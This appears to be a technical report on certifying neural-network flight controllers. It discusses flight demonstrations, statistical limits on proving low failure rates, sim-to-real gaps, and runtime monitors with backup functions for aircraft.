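The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for flight tests. Its learned air-combat agents come from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2020, competing agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then defeated an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator (DARPA, 2023). Agents first controlled the real aircraft in December 2022, and it had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to a programme update reported by DefenseScoop (2024). That September, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for the first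 time. The flights were continuing in 2024 (DARPA, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace*, 2024).

The test team increased the risk in stages. According to the deputy commandant of the Test Pilot School, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), they began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally had the aircraft approach each other nose to nose. This let the pilots see how an agent behaved in easier situations before two fighters flew towards each other at high speed.

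Two pilots in the X-62A monitored the systems and switched between agents. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) and Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, both report that the pilots did not have to take over from the AI during the dogfights. The base says that the pilots could disengage the AI independently, and that the lack of such control was one reason machine learning had historically been prohibited.

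The officials would not reveal how often the X-62A beat the human pilot. They said the flights were meant to show that such agents can be tested safely. For that purpose, the absence of takeovers matters more than the score, but it depends partly on how much the pilots trust the agent. They may disengage an agent that would have recovered, or let one continue through a mistake. DARPA evidently considered this important, since it held simulator sessions in January 2023 to study when pilots trusted the AI, and planned flights on the same subject.

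The Washington Times reports that the team retrained the agents daily during the campaign and reprogrammed the flights overnight. This can quickly correct differences between the simulator and the aircraft, but the 21 flights therefore tested a series of agents, each of which flew only some of them.

### Centaur in the Gripen E

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing put an air-combat agent called Centaur into a Gripen E fighter. Saab (2025) announced three successful flights, the first on 28 May, in which Centaur controlled the aircraft. The agent manoeuvred for combat beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar and other sensors, and signalled to the pilot when to fire. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the opponent on the third flight, on 3 June, was a Gripen D with a human pilot, and that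 the weapons were simulated. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that a safety pilot on board could take control and that the customer was the Swedish military's procurement agency.

Accounts of the first two flights conflict. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) describes all three as flights of the real aircraft. *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (Shephard Media, 2025) says that the first two took place "via a simulator" and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense, Saab stresses that the third flight was against "a real Gripen D aircraft". Perhaps the first two were real flights against simulated opponents, which would explain the confusion. If a pilot did carry out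 the commands by hand, the third flight would be weaker evidence of the agent's reliability, because the pilot could have smoothed or ignored bad commands.

Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning in simulation. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports a Helsing executive's claim that the version flown on 3 June had gained the equivalent of 50 years of pilot experience within a few hours. Even if that means 438,000 hours of simulated flight, the agent's weights were changing throughout training, so those hours don't count as a test of the final version, nor could they reveal an error in the simulator.

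According to Saab, the Gripen was a standard production aircraft and flew in civilian airspace. This suggests that Saab could add the agent without weakening the aircraft's existing safety functions, but it provides little evidence of how often the agent itself would fail.

### Demonstrations and certification evidence

These flights show that a policy trained in simulation can control a real aircraft, but a certification authority needs to know how often the policy will fail. The failure rate is hard to estimate from the published results, partly because each project counted something different.

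| Flights | What the developers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swift | Races lost | 10 of 25 |
| *MonoRace*, policy M23 | Unsuccessful flights | 5 of 43 |
| *RAPTOR* | Distance from the planned path | 17 to 29 cm on the fast figure of eight |
| X-62A | Takeovers by the pilots | None in 21 flights |

M23's best time was between 23 and 24 seconds. At 24 seconds each, the 43 flights would total about 17 minutes, so five failures amount to roughly 17 per hour of racing. Nobody would accept that rate in transport. But the team was trying to win races with a drone it could risk crashing, and the same method would probably fail less often at moderate speeds. The size of the reduction is unknown because no one has flown these policies for thousands of hours.

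The X-62A's record looks much better, but 21 flights are too few to say much. If a single agent had flown all of them and needed a takeover on one flight in ten, the chance of seeing none would still have been

0.9²¹ ≈ 11%

A safety pilot also changes what an accident-free record means. The probability of an accident on a flight is then

P(accident) = P(policy fails) × P(pilot does not recover, given that it fails)

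If a policy fails on one flight in 100 and the pilot recovers from 99 of every 100 failures, there will be one accident in 10,000 flights on average, a hundredth of the rate without the pilot. To estimate the policy's own failure rate, developers have to record every pilot takeover and judge what would have happened without it.

These flights are also not a representative sample of the conditions in an operational design domain. Swift raced in one hall, and the X-62A's pilots planned each exercise and approached the difficult ones gradually, which is sensible flight-test practice. An airliner's policy would encounter weather and faults that nobody had chosen in advance.

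The flights also provide little evidence that a policy would run correctly on a civil aircraft's computer. A Raspberry Pi and a racing drone's flight controller lack the assurance evidence that DO-178C and DO-254 call for, so a successful flight on either provides no evidence about worst-case execution time or bit flips on an avionics computer. The two fighters flew in military programmes, which accept risks under their own rules. Civil developers also have less guidance for policies than for other networks because the first aviation standard for machine learning excludes reinforcement learning.

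To turn a demonstration into certification evidence, a developer would have to freeze the inference model, install it on the intended avionics computer, and define what counts as a failure before the first flight. The flights would have to sample the operational design domain, and all of them would count, including those a pilot cut short. After any change to the policy, the developer would have to justify keeping the earlier results. Under this rule, M17's record would shrink from seven flights to three because the software that supplied the policy's inputs had changed, even though the policy's weights stayed the same.

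## From simulated and real tests to a failure rate

A developer who has frozen a network and counts every flight can work out how low a failure rate those flights support. Suppose each flight fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. Then *n* flights all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

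(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 100 flights can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on at most about 3 per cent of flights. The X-62A's 21 flights without a takeover would support an upper bound of 13 per cent at best.

The rule also works for hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*), and the bound on *λ* is 3/*t*. For the target rates of the three most serious failure conditions, this gives:

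| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours | One aircraft flying without a break | 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*t*, so the 300,000 hours become 474,000.

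Each test counts as a full data point only if it is independent of the others. Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images to test their runway detector, but the images came from only nine flights. If failures depend mainly on the light and weather of the day, the effective sample size is closer to nine, and even with no failures the upper bound on the failure rate would be 28 per cent.

### The case that testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹

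In 1993 two pairs of researchers used arithmetic of this kind to argue that nobody can measure the failure rates required of critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A single copy under test would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

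One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, in which engineers fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first fix and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

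Testing faster than real time helps when a system rarely receives an input. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed would again take more than a million years.

Cheap computing has weakened this part of the argument. If a developer rents 10,000 computers and each simulates flight at ten times real speed, together they complete 30 million hours in 12.5 days and 3 billion hours in 3.4 years. That is expensive but no longer out of the question. If simulated hours are worth as much as real ones, computing power is no longer the main obstacle.

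Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs as if they failed independently. If each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but a shared weakness might make the true rate 10⁻⁷. A 100-year test would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers would then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. The two networks in the runway sign classifier might also fail together more often than independence predicts.

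### Bayesian arguments

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ

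where *a* and *b* describe the prior belief. For an analyst who starts with no opinion at all, they reduce this to *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours, it first has to run for 10⁹ hours.

A strong prior belief changes the result, but the tests then contribute very little. With *a* = 1, the median time to failure is *b* + *t*₀. If an analyst starts out believing the median is a million hours and then sees 1,000 hours of perfect operation, the median rises only to 1,001,000 hours.

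The prior therefore needs its own evidence, and a developer's past successes provide only limited evidence. If *n* earlier projects all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. There are hardly any earlier projects to count for safety-critical neural networks in aircraft.

A later Bayesian reply puts part of the prior belief on perfection, the idea that Rushby uses to explain why assurance work reduces failures. Let *q* be the probability that a function can never fail dangerously, and let *y* be the probability that an imperfect one survives the first *n* flights. If the first *n* flights all succeed, the next *n* will succeed too with probability

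(*q* + (1 − *q*)*y*²) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*y*)

For *q* = 0.9, this is at least 97 per cent for any *y*, compared with an even chance for the analyst without an opinion. The argument is sound, but someone has to justify the 0.9. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) consider how to check such judgements.

The argument from perfection is of little use for a runway finder that is known to miss some images. It works better for a surrogate network with a table of corrected answers, because the doubt there is mostly about whether the table and the program are correct.

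Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that the failure-rate bounds from testing are too high for avionics, but questions whether the software itself has to be so reliable.

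There is also the chance that the whole analysis is mistaken. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as required often turn out to be wrong. Suppose an analysis gives 10⁻⁹ per hour but has a 1 per cent chance of resting on a false assumption, in which case the rate is 10⁻⁶. The expected rate is then

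0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

which is 11 times the claimed rate and comes almost entirely from the 1 per cent. For a network trained in simulation, the assumption most likely to be false is that the simulator is realistic.

### What simulated tests add

The simplest way to use a simulator is to draw conditions at random, in the proportions expected in service, and count the failures. This wastes most of the runs on easy cases. Importance sampling draws difficult conditions more often and corrects for it afterwards. If a condition *x* has probability *f*(*x*) in service and the developer draws it with probability *g*(*x*), each failure counts with the weight *f*/*g*:

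*p̂* = (1/*N*) · Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) · *f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of runs, and *I* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Suppose low sun over a wet runway occurs on one approach in 10,000, and a runway finder fails on half of those approaches and no others. Its failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so ordinary sampling produces one failure in 20,000 runs on average. The developer instead simulates low sun in half of 1,000 runs and sees about 250 failures. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of low sun divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The standard error is 5 to 6 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 7 million runs to reach the same precision.

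The reduction in test runs depends on the developer knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the network also fails on one in 1,000 ordinary approaches, perhaps because of an unusual taxiway. There is a 61 per cent chance that the 500 ordinary runs will contain no such failure, in which case the developer would report a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ when the true rate is about 10⁻³. The weights given to each condition can also be wrong. If low sun over a wet runway is ten times as common in service as the developer assumed, the failures it causes will also be ten times as common as estimated.

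Durand and colleagues use a program that builds a rough statistical map of the conditions in which the runway detector fails, picks new test points that should improve the map, and calculates a failure probability by importance sampling. In their demonstration, they varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway. They stopped early, after 33 iterations, with an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, above the target of 10⁻⁴ per approach. They suggest that the developer could switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

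The demonstration is persuasive about efficiency, but 5.8 × 10⁻³ is not really a failure probability per approach, because each test point is a single position and an aircraft on approach passes through every distance in turn. The map also estimates the results between test points, where a small patch of failures could go unnoticed.

Developers can also search for failures without estimating how often they occur. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to control disturbances, such as gusts or the movements of another aircraft, and search for the most likely sequence that makes the system fail. This is a good way to find faults, but developers can't apply the rule of three to the results because the search doesn't sample cases at random. If a million searches find no failure, the system may be safe or the search method may be poor.

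Some methods go below 3/*n* by assuming a shape for the distribution of results. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certification scheme in which an authority sets the acceptable failure probability and a statistical tool, RoMA, checks whether the network meets it. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates the chance that a score exceeds a threshold.

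If 1,000 scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 is eight standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding the threshold is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Without that assumption, 1,000 scores below the threshold show only that the probability is below about 0.003, at 95 per cent confidence. If one change in 10,000 sets off a different kind of error, the sample has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and the true probability is at least 10⁻⁴. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution and that the result depends on how the tool draws its samples.

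All these methods estimate how often the network fails in the simulator. If the simulator never draws glare, a billion simulated approaches will contain no failures due to glare, and the calculated bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹ on the failure rate will apply only to approaches without glare.

### The limit set by paired flights

To connect the two worlds, a developer can run paired tests, in which the simulator repeats a real flight under the same conditions. Every real failure belongs to one of two groups: the simulated twin failed as well, or it succeeded. The first group cannot be more common than simulated failures in general, so

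P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real flight fails and simulated twin succeeds)

This bound counts only the differences between simulator and reality that turn a simulated success into a real failure, whereas the *Tδ* bound counts every difference. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same kind of reasoning for assumptions in general, in which one estimates how likely an assumption is to hold and, to be cautious, supposes that the system fails whenever it does not.

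More computing can bring the bound on the first term close to the network's true failure rate in simulation. After 100 million simulated flights with no failure, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁸. The second term is the probability that a real flight fails while its simulated twin succeeds. If a developer flies 100 pairs and never sees this happen, the rule of three bounds the term at about 3 per cent, which makes the total 3.000003 per cent. (Two bounds that each hold with 95 per cent confidence hold together with only 90 per cent.) Reducing the second bound to 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 paired flights with no such failure, and the developer would need the same number of real flights without a simulator.

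If all 100 real flights succeed, no pair of real and simulated flights can include a real failure that the simulator missed, however bad the simulator is. A hundred successful pairs therefore provide little evidence of whether the simulator can predict failures. To test this, the developer needs real flights that fail or nearly fail, and few developers are willing to arrange those with a full-size aircraft.

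Pairs of simulated and real tests also lose their value if engineers adjust the simulator until it matches the real results. They have to finish adjusting the simulator first and then test it on new flights.

The same number of real flights can support a lower failure rate if the developer can argue that the simulator is doubtful only in certain conditions. Suppose low sun occurs on 1 per cent of flights, and the developer flies all 100 pairs in low sun without a bad case. Low sun then adds at most 0.01 × 3 per cent = 0.0003 to the failure probability. The developer must still argue that the simulator is reliable for the other 99 per cent of flights, for example because simulated images have matched real ones in clear weather for years. That argument might be right, but the 100 pairs don't support it because they were all flown in low sun.

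### Measuring the gap directly

A pair of flights gives more information if engineers compare measurements instead of just success and failure. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, do this one step at a time. They put the real machine in a randomly chosen state, give it a random command, and measure how far its next state lies from the model's prediction. After *N* such trials they take the largest difference, *Λ*, as their estimate of the gap. With confidence

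1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ

at most a share *ε* of further trials will exceed *Λ*. For *N* = 300 and *ε* = 0.01, the confidence is 95 per cent. This is the rule of three again, with "exceeds the largest difference so far" in place of "fails".

They then add a random error of up to *Λ* to every step of the simulation and test the controller under these harsher conditions. The method does not need a very detailed model. For both a four-legged robot and the small robots of Georgia Tech's Robotarium, the researchers used a model that can only move forward and turn. The controllers that passed in simulation then steered the real robots around obstacles without further tuning.

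For an aircraft, one difficulty would be that the guarantee covers only a single step. At ten steps a second, a ten-minute flight has 6,000 steps, and with *ε* = 0.01 the real aircraft could exceed *Λ* on 60 of them. To be 99.9 per cent confident that the aircraft would stay within *Λ* for a whole flight, *ε* would have to be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which would take around 18 million independent trials.

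The other difficulty is that the simulated errors are independent from step to step. Let *Λ* be 1 centimetre in one direction, and suppose nothing corrects the errors. Over 100 steps, independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 centimetre typically add up to about 6 centimetres, while a steady error of 1 centimetre, from a crosswind or a misaligned sensor, adds up to a metre. Both kinds of error stay within *Λ* at each step, but random simulation will almost never produce the steady one.

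The size of the gap may also depend on the machine's state and the command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, therefore calculate a separate limit on the gap for each state and command. To show the effect of ignoring random noise, they used an earlier method that ignores it to design a controller for a small wheeled robot. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point in the simulator Gazebo.

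The paper's method averages over many noisy runs before it calculates the limit. The inequality it uses requires 10,000 runs for each combination of state and command to estimate an average to within a tenth of the noise's standard deviation with 99 per cent confidence. That many runs are practical in a simulator but not on an aircraft, which may be why the paper measures the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and assumes that the simulator is close to reality. Despite its title, the paper doesn't measure the gap between the simulator and a real machine.

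### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

The paired bound is a worst case. A developer who wants a good estimate of an average can do better by using real tests to correct the simulator. Let *Y* be the results of *n* real tests and *F* those of their simulated twins. The developer also runs a very large number of other simulated tests from the same mix of conditions. The combined estimate is

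average of *Y* − *c* · (average of *F* over the twins − average of *F* over all simulated tests)

If the simulated twins failed more often than simulated tests in general, the real flights probably faced harder conditions than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate. With *c* = 1, the estimate is the simulated average plus the mean difference between real flights and their twins.

How much this helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between *Y* and *F*. If *σ*² is the variance of a single real test, and *σ*_F and *σ*_Y are the two standard deviations, the variance of the estimate is

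(*σ*_Y² − 2*cρσ*_Y*σ*_F + *c*²*σ*_F²) / *n*

It is smallest for *c* = *ρσ*_Y/*σ*_F, where it equals *σ*²(1 − *ρ*²)/*n*. So *n* paired tests are as precise as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) real tests alone. For 100 pairs with a correlation of 0.9 this is

100 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 526

With a correlation of 0.5, the same 100 pairs are worth only 133 real tests.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried a method of this kind, called SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single picture. They paired each real trial with the average of simulated trials from 20 slightly different starting positions. They then calculated 90 per cent confidence intervals from 60 pairs at a time and compared them with intervals from the real trials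 alone.

| What they tested | Correlation | Benefit from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up a tomato, tried on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials saved |
| The same policy without the hardest starting position | −0.05 | None |

In the first experiment, up to 700 extra simulated trials narrowed the interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.160, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the formula, 60 pairs with a correlation of 0.72 should be worth about 125 real trials, a saving of about half. The actual saving was roughly a quarter, at least partly because SureSim fixes *c* at 1 and uses intervals that remain valid for small samples. This caution seems justified, because in a test where one simulator stood in for reality, the intervals from a rival method that estimates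 the best *c* from the data missed the true value more often as the researchers added simulations.

Additional simulation soon stopped narrowing the intervals. In the second experiment, they had nearly reached their limit after 500 extra trials, and the researchers repeated simulated trials up to a total of 50,000 to confirm the limit. The 60 real trials determined how precisely the researchers could estimate the simulator's bias.

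The third row of the table is the most useful warning. The policy, robot and simulator were the same as in the second row, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers left out one starting position. The simulator evidently predicted that this position was harder than the others, but not which objects would cause trouble at the easy positions. Similarly, an aircraft simulator's results might correlate well with real landings overall because it predicts that strong crosswinds make landings worse, even if it can't predict which landings in calm air will go wrong.

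The extra simulated objects also came from a public collection, not from the same source as the real objects. Badithela and colleagues removed those with no real counterpart, but the guarantee strictly requires both sets to come from the same distribution.

Most of the gain disappears when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵ and the developer flies 100 pairs. Almost certainly, none of the real flights or their twins fail. Both averages over the pairs are then zero, and the estimate is *c* times the simulated failure rate. The developer can't use the pairs to correct this estimate or to calculate a correlation. When real and simulated failures are equally rare, *ρ* is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator predicts, so measuring it requires several real failures. At 10⁻⁵ per flight, observing ten would take about a million flights.

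Even a high correlation wouldn't be enough. For 1,000 paired flights to provide as much evidence as 3 billion flights, 1 − *ρ*² would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which means a correlation above 0.9999998. Combined estimators are useful for measuring a success rate of 80 or 95 per cent, where they can reduce the number of real trials by perhaps a fifth or a quarter. They are of little use for showing that a network meets even the target for a major failure condition.

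### How a simulator earns credit

Engineers nevertheless rely on simulators for many decisions, including ones about safety, and have recognised ways to decide how far to trust them. Under NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, engineers rate a simulation on several factors, including how well it matches measurements, where its input data come from, how uncertain its results are and what record it has from earlier use. A high rating applies only to the purpose for which it was given.

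European researchers in a project called RoCS have worked on guidance for using simulation to certify helicopters. Simulation is attractive because some of the manoeuvres a manufacturer has to demonstrate, such as landing after an engine failure, are dangerous to fly. The guidance distinguishes between the conditions in which engineers have compared the simulator with flight data and those in which they want to use its predictions. Engineers have to justify any extrapolation beyond the conditions they have tested this way.

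Good results for a hovering quadcopter don't justify using the same simulator for a racing drone. For a learned network, the range of conditions in which a simulator is valid also depends on how realistic the network's inputs are. A simulator may reproduce an aircraft's motion very well in all weathers but produce realistic images only for clear days.

A comparison with flight data also needs figures for uncertainty. Suppose a simulator predicts that an aircraft loses 12.0 metres of height after an engine failure and flight tests give 13.5. The flight measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.6 metres, the simulator's inputs contribute 0.8 and its numerical errors 0.1. Together these come to

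√(0.6² + 0.8² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.0 metre

so the simulator probably underestimates the loss by somewhere between −0.5 and 3.5 metres, taking two standard uncertainties each way. If the rules allow a loss of 20 metres, the simulator is good enough, because 12.0 + 3.5 = 15.5.

The same accuracy may be far too low for estimating a failure rate. Suppose the simulator gives touchdown errors with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 metres, and a landing fails if the error exceeds 50 metres. The failure probability is then 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the real standard deviation is 11 metres, the probability is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times as high. Engineers would normally be happy with a simulator that is right to within 10 per cent. Measuring the real standard deviation that closely would take about 50 independent landings, and engineers would also have to assume that the normal distribution holds out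 to five standard deviations, where they have no data. The simulator that Bahnam and colleagues used for their racing drones had a much cruder form of the same weakness.

Developers can choose flight tests that check the simulator where its errors would matter most. Durand and colleagues suggest flying the points their search selected, many of which lie near the boundary between success and failure. If the real detector fails on the same side of that boundary as the simulated one, this is better evidence than the same number of easy approaches, because the simulator could have been wrong there. It still doesn't show that a simulated failure rate of 10⁻⁷ holds in real flight, but it supports the claim that the developer has found the main ways the network fails.

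Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers should design systems so that no single piece of complex software needs an extremely low failure rate. They cite guidelines from the British nuclear industry, under which engineers may not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it is. Any further reliability has to come from separate safety mechanisms.

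## Runtime monitors and backup functions

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the network in flight and can hand control to a backup. With a good monitor and backup, an aircraft can survive a network error that no test revealed, including one caused by a difference between simulation and reality. The developer has to show that the monitor detects the dangerous errors early enough for the backup to act.

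### From the network to the backup

The usual design appears in the industry standard ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline by computing commands from camera images, and a switch passes those commands on. An input manager checks data from the other sensors, for example by rejecting a heading of 400 degrees. A safety monitor uses the checked data to calculate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the switch takes its commands from a recovery function instead, such as a conventional program that brakes. The network can resume control once the aircraft is back within the threshold.

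In a system with a neural network, a monitor, a switch and a backup, only the network may lack conventional assurance. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper by contributors to the standard of that name, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the other three parts need the assurance level of the function they protect. If a steering failure could be catastrophic, for example, all three need Level A.

The standard's example is a system that US Air Force F-16s carry to avoid flying into the ground. In this example, the pilot is treated as the function without assurance. The system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and an autopilot takes over when impact is imminent. This works without determining whether the pilot has fainted or misread an instrument, just as a monitor of this kind can work without determining why a network went wrong.

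A monitor is useful only where a backup also works. If *M* is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect errors and *B* the set in which some backup can keep the aircraft safe, the system covers

*M* ∩ *B*

which means the conditions in both sets. If the monitor needs GPS and the backup needs a dry runway for braking, the network may steer only where there is GPS reception and the runway is dry.

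### Switching early enough

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit it must not cross. ASTM counts the whole system as failed if the backup takes over but the aircraft still crosses the limit. Designers must therefore allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, is a convenient example. Boeing required it to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Suppose the aircraft moves at speed *v* and points away from the centreline by an angle *θ*. The backup starts to turn it after a delay *t*, with a turning radius *R*. For a limit *D*, the monitor's threshold can be no more than

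*d* = *D* − *v* · *t* · sin *θ* − *R*(1 − cos *θ*)

At 10 metres per second, with an angle of 5 degrees, a delay of one second and a radius of 100 metres, the threshold is 1.5 − 0.87 − 0.38 = 0.25 metres, which ordinary steering might well exceed. At half the speed, the threshold rises to 0.68 metres.

The monitor's own calculation also takes time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose a monitor that works out every state the system could reach in the near future and checks that a safety proof holds in all of them. If it reads the state every *ε* seconds and the backup needs *h* seconds, each check must look ahead

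2*ε* + *h*

and finish in less than *ε*. One *ε* passes while the monitor calculates, and the result has to stay valid for another *ε* until the next one is ready. For readings every 0.1 seconds and a backup that needs 5 seconds, the monitor must look 5.2 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues report that their monitor detected violations with little extra computation in a satellite rendezvous task.

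Predicting further ahead makes false alarms more likely. If the monitor has to allow for any command the network might give next, and the aircraft can accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft could move ½ × 5.2² ≈ 13.5 metres to either side in 5.2 seconds. On a runway 30 metres wide, the monitor could then rule out an excursion only while the aircraft was within 1.5 metres of the centreline, even before allowing for the aircraft's width.

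### What different monitors catch

| Monitor | What it checks | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | Whether the inputs are possible and up to date | Dead sensors, wrong units, late images | A sharp image of a taxiway that resembles the runway |
| Unfamiliar-input detection | Whether the input resembles the training data | Night images, for a network trained on daytime ones | Errors on images that look ordinary |
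| Physical consistency | Whether the output fits the aircraft's motion or another sensor | A sudden jump in position, or an output that stays the same while the aircraft moves | Slow drift, and errors that affect both sources |
| Safe-set check | Whether the aircraft is in a safe state and will remain in one | Any error that moves the aircraft towards the limit | Errors in the monitor's own estimate of the aircraft's state |

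An unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. A GE study published by the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), reports results for small networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading from simulated runway images. One network, trained only on afternoon images, had an average squared error of 3.27 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. Its error was also 3.27 on overcast images, which were missing from its training data too. A detector that rejected everything except sunny afternoon images would prevent the night errors but raise false alarms on overcast images.

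A network's own estimate of its uncertainty can fail in the opposite direction, as it did when Daedalean's network was overconfident on unfamiliar runways.

Physical consistency checks are good at finding sudden faults, and the Delft racing team added one after vibration corrupted its drone's accelerometer readings. Gradual errors are harder to detect. A monitor that allows changes of 10 centimetres per reading would miss a position estimate drifting by 1 centimetre per reading, even though at ten readings a second the estimate would be wrong by 1.5 metres after 15 seconds.

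Safe-set checks can catch the widest range of errors because they don't depend on the cause. They are also the best protection against the sim-to-real gap, provided they measure the real aircraft's state with sensors the network does not use.

### The TaxiNet trials

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace combined several monitors for Boeing's taxiing system. Three of them estimated the distance from the centreline without the network. The preferred monitor added up velocity measurements from GPS. A second used conventional edge detection to find the painted line in images, and its estimate could also reset the GPS-based position. The third added up accelerations from inertial sensors and was used only when the other two were unavailable.

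This order follows from arithmetic. Over 30 seconds, a constant velocity error of 5 centimetres per second produces a position error of 1.5 metres, while a constant acceleration error of 1 centimetre per second squared produces one of 4.5 metres.

Conventional software selected the monitor with the highest confidence and predicted where the aircraft would go and where it could stop. It then let the aircraft continue, slowed it or stopped it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data, which helped determine when to resume after slowing or stopping.

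To produce errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases.

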